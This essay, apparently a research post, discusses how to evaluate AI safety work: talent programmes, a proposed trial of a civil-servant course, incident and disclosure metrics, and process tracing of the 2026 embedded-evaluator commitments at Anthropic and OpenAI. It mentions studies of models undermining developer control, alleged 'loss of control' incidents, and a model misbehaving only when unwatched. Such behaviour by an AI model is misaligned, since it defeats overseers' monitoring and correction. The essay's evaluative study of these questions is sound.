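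Organisations that train people to work on AI safety have enough participants for useful comparisons but have published very few. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 of them, including MATS and the Horizon fellowship. None had published results for a comparison group or set its measures of success before a cohort started. Only two gave the response rate for the survey they based their claims on. Funders have spent at least $70 million on such programmes.

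Most of the evidence comes from participants' own accounts. According to *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 10% of alumni thought the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months. *Where do MATS alumni go?* describes a later survey of 123 alumni as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful people, and treats their views of how MATS affected them as subjective. Thomas-Walters notes that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen may well have entered the field without help.

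Some evaluators have looked at careers directly. Holton and Yagudin, in Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, traced 101 participants before and after the camp and judged whether those who went on to do more safety research would have succeeded anyway. Tracing careers avoids relying on participants' memories, but the counterfactual is still the assessors' opinion. The camp commissioned the assessment, and Arb's directors had attended the camp. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 people from nine fellowships and finds that about 80% still work in AI safety. Clay asked for help estimating how many would have done so without a fellowship.

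Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got into a programme with those who narrowly missed out, 18 months after the decision. Near the cutoff, selection is partly luck, so the two groups should be similar. Evaluators could find many of the outcomes in public records. Most cohorts are too small for a reliable result, so several programmes would have to pool their data. The comparison would also provide little evidence about the strongest applicants, who may account for most of a programme's value. It would understate the benefit if rejected applicants joined a similar fellowship.

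Ryan Kidd of MATS objected in the discussion to going further and assigning places by lottery. He argued that every cohort matters because AI may be only a few years from becoming extremely capable. That is a serious objection to turning away good applicants for an experiment, but it doesn't apply to a study of applicants MATS has already rejected.

Leaf, which helps British teenagers explore how to do good, has come closest to this. *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* describes how Leaf followed up accepted and narrowly rejected applicants three months after its 2023 fellowship and adjusted for remaining differences between them. The results were disappointing, and Leaf shifted its priority from residential programmes to cheaper online courses, although the evidence for those came largely from application numbers and participants' own reports.

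Even a good study of careers would leave open whether the government gained anything by hiring a fellow. If an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled the job, it gained nothing, and Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programmes had published evidence on this. Career outcomes also can't show whether the fellow judges AI risk any better than the other candidate would have.

### A plan for a course

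A course for civil servants on the evidence about AI risk would avoid several of the problems with the MP trial. Suppose 80 teams of five officials apply. Because they applied, few are likely to refuse to take part. Before assigning anyone, the evaluators give all 400 officials a baseline survey with a knowledge test, some short-range forecasts, a question about what would change their minds, and the exercise with the strong or weak safeguard. They also ask whom each official talks to about AI at work, so they can check for spillover later.

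The evaluators then pair similar teams and toss a coin to decide which team in each pair takes the AI course. The other team takes an equally long course on an unrelated subject and gets the AI course after 18 months. The unrelated course makes it less likely that any difference between the teams comes from time away from the office. Teams in frequent contact should go into the same group.

Before the course begins, the evaluators publish the outcomes they will measure. The main measure of belief is a score out of 20 for how well officials respond to evidence in both directions. The main measure of decisions is whether, before approving an AI system, a team writes down which test result would have led it to refuse. This measure rewards neither strictness nor leniency. Assessors read the documents without knowing which course each team took. The evaluators also record how worried the officials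 are, but don't count a change in either direction as success.

At six months, officials take new versions of the tests, and the evaluators score the forecasts that have resolved. At 18 months, the evaluators repeat the tests and collect the teams' documents. They should follow people who change jobs and keep every team in its original group, because dropping the least interested officials from one group would bias the comparison. Hjort and colleagues reached at least one official in 81% of their municipalities after 15 to 24 months, so a good response is possible even after a long delay.

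The trial could detect an average gain of roughly one mark if three-quarters of the officials respond, scores typically vary by about four marks, teammates' scores are slightly correlated, and baseline scores predict later ones fairly well. It would be much less sensitive to changes in decisions. With 40 teams in each group, it could reliably detect a rise from 30% to 60% in the share of teams that write down a refusal condition, but not a rise from 30% to 40%. Several departments would have to run the same trial to detect the smaller rise.

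The evaluators and the funder should agree beforehand on what would count as failure:

- The 95% confidence interval for the gain in the evidence score lies entirely below one mark, which they have chosen as the smallest gain worth paying for. A result that is merely "not significant" could mean that the trial was too small.
- Officials become more worried, or less worried, but don't respond any better to evidence. The course has then persuaded them without improving their judgement.
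- Scores rise at six months and return to the comparison group's level by 18.
- Beliefs improve, but several trials together rule out a worthwhile change in how teams make decisions.

If the last of these happened, more briefing would probably be a poor use of the money. The department could instead add a question to its approval form about which test result would lead to a refusal. Evaluators could assign the new form to some teams at random in the same way.

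## What evidence would show that AI became safer as a result?

A trial of the civil servants' course could show that it changed how teams approve AI systems, but not that the systems they approved were safer. For the most severe dangers, there is no comparison group because the few developers all influence one another. The catastrophe also may never happen, even without the intervention.

If better judgement at the developers cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1% a year to 0.5%, the chance of getting through ten years without one would rise from 90% to 95%. Someone who initially thought the intervention had a 50% chance of working should raise that to only 51% after ten years without a catastrophe. Evaluators therefore have to look for signs that appear earlier.

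### From a promise to fewer accidents

A safety commitment usually comes first. Before the Paris summit in February 2025, over 16 frontier developers had promised to follow safety plans. Anthropic welcomed these promises but argued that governments still needed to enforce transparency about the plans.

A company can also rewrite a promise before it becomes hard to keep. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), with stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It released its first ASL-3 model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company still had not published the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy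 set thresholds for ASL-4. So the original commitment was weak evidence about what Anthropic would do twenty months later.

Enforcement is better evidence because it can require the company to give something up. But a company can follow its rule exactly and still take no action if it measures the danger badly. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, partly from a staff survey, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not the argument for it. The survey sample was too small, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

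METR raised a similar problem in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, as saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. Anthropic's response will be a better test of its policy than the policy's wording.

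Resources are harder to fake than promises, but totals can mislead. If a company doubles its safety budget from $10 million to $20 million while its whole research budget grows from $100 million to $400 million, safety's share falls from 10% to 5%. Companies can also change what they count as safety work. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Jan Leike, who had co-led that research, later said the company had broken its promise. Sam Altman then reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20% for "safety", a much broader category that could include work OpenAI would have done anyway.

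Delaying a model's release protects customers and anyone they might harm with it. It does less about dangers inside the company, because staff can keep using the model. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If they use such a model to build its successor, delaying its public release may not slow the development of more dangerous systems.

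Faster disclosure of incidents helps other developers fix the same fault. But a company that gets better at finding its own failures can appear to disclose them more slowly. If it normally discloses incidents after ten days, and a new search of its records turns up a break-in from six months earlier, disclosing that break-in raises its average delay.

The number of reported incidents has the same weakness. Suppose AI agents cause 100 accidents a year and companies report 20 of them. New rules then cut accidents to 60 and raise the share reported to 60%. The public count rises from 20 to 36, although accidents have fallen by 40%. Lawsuits can also reveal hidden cases. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November and alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Even if the allegation is correct, we can't tell from it whether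 such incidents are becoming more common, because nobody made a similar count in earlier years.

Evaluators could count only incidents that are hard to hide, such as break-ins that the victim notices. These are rare, so the count could fall by chance. If there are four a year on average, there is about a 24% chance of a year with two or fewer even if safety hasn't changed. Evaluators should also divide by the amount of work AI agents do, since a constant number of accidents is an improvement if that work has tripled. Milder incidents are reassuring only if small failures and catastrophic ones have similar causes. A model that had learned to misbehave only when nobody was watching would lead to fewer incident reports and could be more dangerous.

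No single measure is enough to show that AI became safer, but some combinations are fairly persuasive. If a company reports more of its own failures, outsiders find fewer failures that it missed, and serious accidents per hour of agent work fall for several years, its systems have probably become safer in ordinary use.

### Tracing the cause of a single decision

Even if AI became safer, the people who campaigned for safer AI may not have contributed to the improvement. Researchers can use process tracing to test a causal claim about a single case. They estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, then use Bayes' rule to update the probability that the claim is true.

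Suppose a regulator orders developers to monitor all their internal tests, three months after a campaign briefed its staff. Evaluators start with a 20% chance that the briefing caused the decision, meaning that the regulator would not have issued the order without it. They then find an internal document that cites the briefing. They think there was a 40% chance of finding one if the briefing was the cause, since officials often don't write down their reasons. If it wasn't, they put the chance at 5%, because officials sometimes cite whatever supports a decision they have already made. The new probability is:

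(0.20 × 0.40) ÷ (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.08 ÷ 0.12 = 67%

The document has this much effect because it was eight times as likely if the claim was true as if it was false. Most clues are much weaker. Suppose the evaluators had found only that the official who drafted the order attended the briefing. They might expect this 90% of the time if the briefing was the cause, but also 75% of the time if it wasn't, because the campaign invited everyone who worked on AI. Attendance would then raise the probability from 20% to only 23%.

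Learning that the official did not attend would change the probability more than learning that they did, lowering it from 20% to 9%. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), calls a check like this a "hoop test", because a claim must pass it to remain plausible but gains little by passing. He calls evidence like the document, which would be surprising if the claim were false, a "smoking gun". Failing to find a smoking gun weakens the claim only slightly, so if the evaluators searched the files and found no document, the probability would fall to 14%.

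These calculations depend on estimates. If officials at this regulator cite briefings freely, the 5% might really be 20%, and finding the document would raise the probability only to 33%. Evaluators should therefore write down their estimates before they open the files, because after finding a document they may be tempted to decide that it would otherwise have been very unlikely. They also shouldn't count the same evidence twice, since a second memo by the same official adds almost nothing.

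### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

The embedded-evaluator commitments of September 2026 are a good case for this method because the promises and much of what followed are public. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

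Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive this access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can object publicly without revealing the redacted material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the six can't share their work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

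Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its programme a month later in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, each with a limited task:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
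- Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

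This falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". This is convincing because Transluce needs OpenAI's cooperation and has little reason to exaggerate the limits on its access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a board committee will receive the full findings. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. That access matters because, before the Hugging Face attack, staff had seen warning signs that their leaders didn't understand.

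Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that, in many cases, OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides which staff they can interview. In a statement to NPR carried by Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. But Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo, one of the assessors, can publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it couldn't examine.

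It is too early to know whether embedding has made either company safer. Neither Apollo's pilot nor Transluce's is due to finish before January 2027. METR published two reports on Anthropic in November, but they came from a different project. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that this work had begun well before the pledge and was separate from it.

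Those reports do suggest what close access can achieve. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI's own contribution explained most of the change. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details would help other developers go faster.

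### Five possible causes

At least five things could have led to the commitments, and each would have left different traces.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would favour it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The 2026 incidents | Plans that staff first drafted after July and aimed at the faults behind the attacks | A finished plan from before July |
| Staff pressure | Requests for embedded evaluators shortly before 12 September, with leaders' replies | Leaders who had decided before staff asked |
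| Expected regulation | Internal advice that outside review would head off stricter rules | Terms much stronger than anything officials were considering |
| Competition | Messages about matching a rival or reassuring investors | Identical plans at companies with nothing to gain commercially |
| Outside argument | Drafts that borrow from a particular proposal, or a leader who changed position after reading it | Leaders who had known the proposal for years and ignored it |

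The timing suggests that the incidents prompted the pledges. The pledges came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier in development. But The Decoder reports that before July, Amodei had already called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, with a government agency able to block unsafe models. Testing is not the same as embedding evaluators, so the incidents could still explain why he went further.

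The argument for deeper access is older still. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that evaluators who can only send questions to a model will miss too much, and METR made a related case in January 2025. The companies had also accepted outside testing in principle. Amodei (2023) told a Senate committee that Anthropic had submitted its models to independent evaluators, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) called such assessments critical. METR's *Featured Research* lists five reviews and other joint projects with developers between October 2025 and May 2026. Outside review was therefore growing before the incidents, and some form of embedding might have followed anyway.

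Competition is the most likely explanation for the timing of Altman's pledge, since he made it within hours of Amodei's. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to look trustworthy, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The case that this motivated Anthropic would be stronger if its documents or messages from the time linked the evaluators to the share sale.

OpenAI's announcement mentioned the White House Accord but not Altman's pledge, as thezvi points out, which is some evidence that politics influenced what OpenAI eventually did. Suppose there was a 50% chance that OpenAI would have dropped the programme without the Accord. We might expect the announcement to cite the Accord 80% of the time if OpenAI would have dropped it, and 50% of the time if not, because even then a company likes to be seen keeping an agreement with the president. The citation then raises the probability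 only to 62%. California's lawsuit became news in the same week, but OpenAI had to negotiate with four organisations first, so the suit can have affected little more than the timing.

Staff pressure is the hardest cause to assess from outside. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, says he asked colleagues why the company was still haggling with auditors over access that Altman had publicly promised, and nobody had a good answer. His account shows that some staff wanted the pledge kept, but not that staff had prompted it, and the terms OpenAI settled on suggest that such pressure had limited influence.

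These causes could also have worked together. If Anthropic would not have made its pledge without the July incidents, and would not have thought of embedding without the earlier papers, then the pledge depended completely on both, and it would be a mistake to give each half the credit. An argument can therefore seem to achieve nothing for years and still be necessary. The companies' planning documents from June to September would probably settle more than any further public evidence.

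### Results that would count against targeting

Supporters of targeting influential institutions should be able to say what would change their minds. One discouraging result would be that beliefs converge but decisions stay the same. For example, the leaders of all the main developers might come to agree with independent evaluators about how fast AI was improving and which safeguards were failing, but for the next three years still train and release models on the schedule they would have followed anyway. This would show that inaccurate beliefs had not been the main obstacle to making AI safer.

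In 2026, Anthropic's McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and Amodei urged the industry to slow down while Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic delayed its next model's training and stopped general releases of advanced models at the end of November, so its decisions may have been starting to reflect its beliefs. METR's reports had come out less than four weeks earlier. That timing is weak evidence that the reports contributed, because Anthropic already had the same data and more.

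It would also be a bad sign if institutions that nobody targeted changed just as much. Suppose a campaign briefs ten regulators, and the number that require incident reports rises from two to six. If it also rises from two to six among ten similar regulators that the campaign never contacted, the briefings probably made no difference. The second group might have copied the first, but evaluators can check this by looking at dates and documents. If regulators in the second group drafted their rules before the first group had published anything, copying can't explain the result.

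The approach would also fail if safer practice at one developer led to more danger elsewhere, and an evaluator who studied only that developer would report a success. Suppose a careful company does 60% of the world's high-risk AI work and has one serious accident per 1,000 projects, while a careless rival does the other 40% and has three. The overall rate is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 per 1,000. The careful company then adopts checks that halve its accident rate but slow it down, and half of its work moves to the rival. The overall rate rises by a quarter, to 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.25 per 1,000, although neither company has become less careful.

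To detect whether risk has moved between companies, evaluators would have to track where customers, researchers and computing power go, and check whether rivals shorten their own tests. Publishing safety information can also move risk this way. If McCandlish is right that the details of Anthropic's acceleration would help others go faster, publishing them could make the world less safe even while better informing the public.

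### Forecasting the risk with and without an intervention

Nobody can observe how much embedded evaluators change the risk of an AI catastrophe, but forecasting panels could help estimate it. Each forecaster would give the chance of a catastrophe by 2040 in two imagined worlds, one where every leading developer has embedded evaluators and one where none does. The organizers should tell them that a lottery decided whether developers have evaluators, so that forecasters don't take the presence of evaluators as a sign that AI had become more dangerous.

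The same people should estimate the risk both with and without evaluators, and the organisers should calculate each person's difference before combining the answers. Suppose four forecasters think evaluators would reduce the risk from 2% to 1.9%, from 5% to 4%, from 20% to 15% and from 40% to 36%, while a fifth puts it at 10% either way. Comparing the medians would show no benefit, because both are 10%, even though four of the five forecasters expect some benefit and the median individual reduction is one percentage point.

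The panel's answers would still depend on views that no early result can settle, such as how large the risk was to begin with. Suppose the AI experts and superforecasters from the 2022 tournament all thought evaluators would remove a tenth of the extinction risk from AI. The experts put that risk at 3%, so they would expect it to fall by 0.3 percentage points. The superforecasters put it at 0.38%, so they would expect a fall of 0.038 points, about an eighth as much.

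Even people close to the subject can misjudge events much nearer in time. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR later estimated a factor of 1.9 for Anthropic, although the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing.

A panel can make its reasoning easier to check by splitting the question into parts. Suppose it estimates a 50% chance that embedded evaluators will find a serious problem the developer had missed, a 40% chance that the developer will then fix it, and a 10% reduction in total risk from fixing such problems. The expected reduction is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2% of the risk. The evaluators' reports in 2027 should help to check the first two estimates, provided that redactions don't hide the answer, but no report can check the third. If another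 panel put the third estimate at 1%, its answer would be ten times smaller, yet both panels could have perfect records on everything that could be checked.
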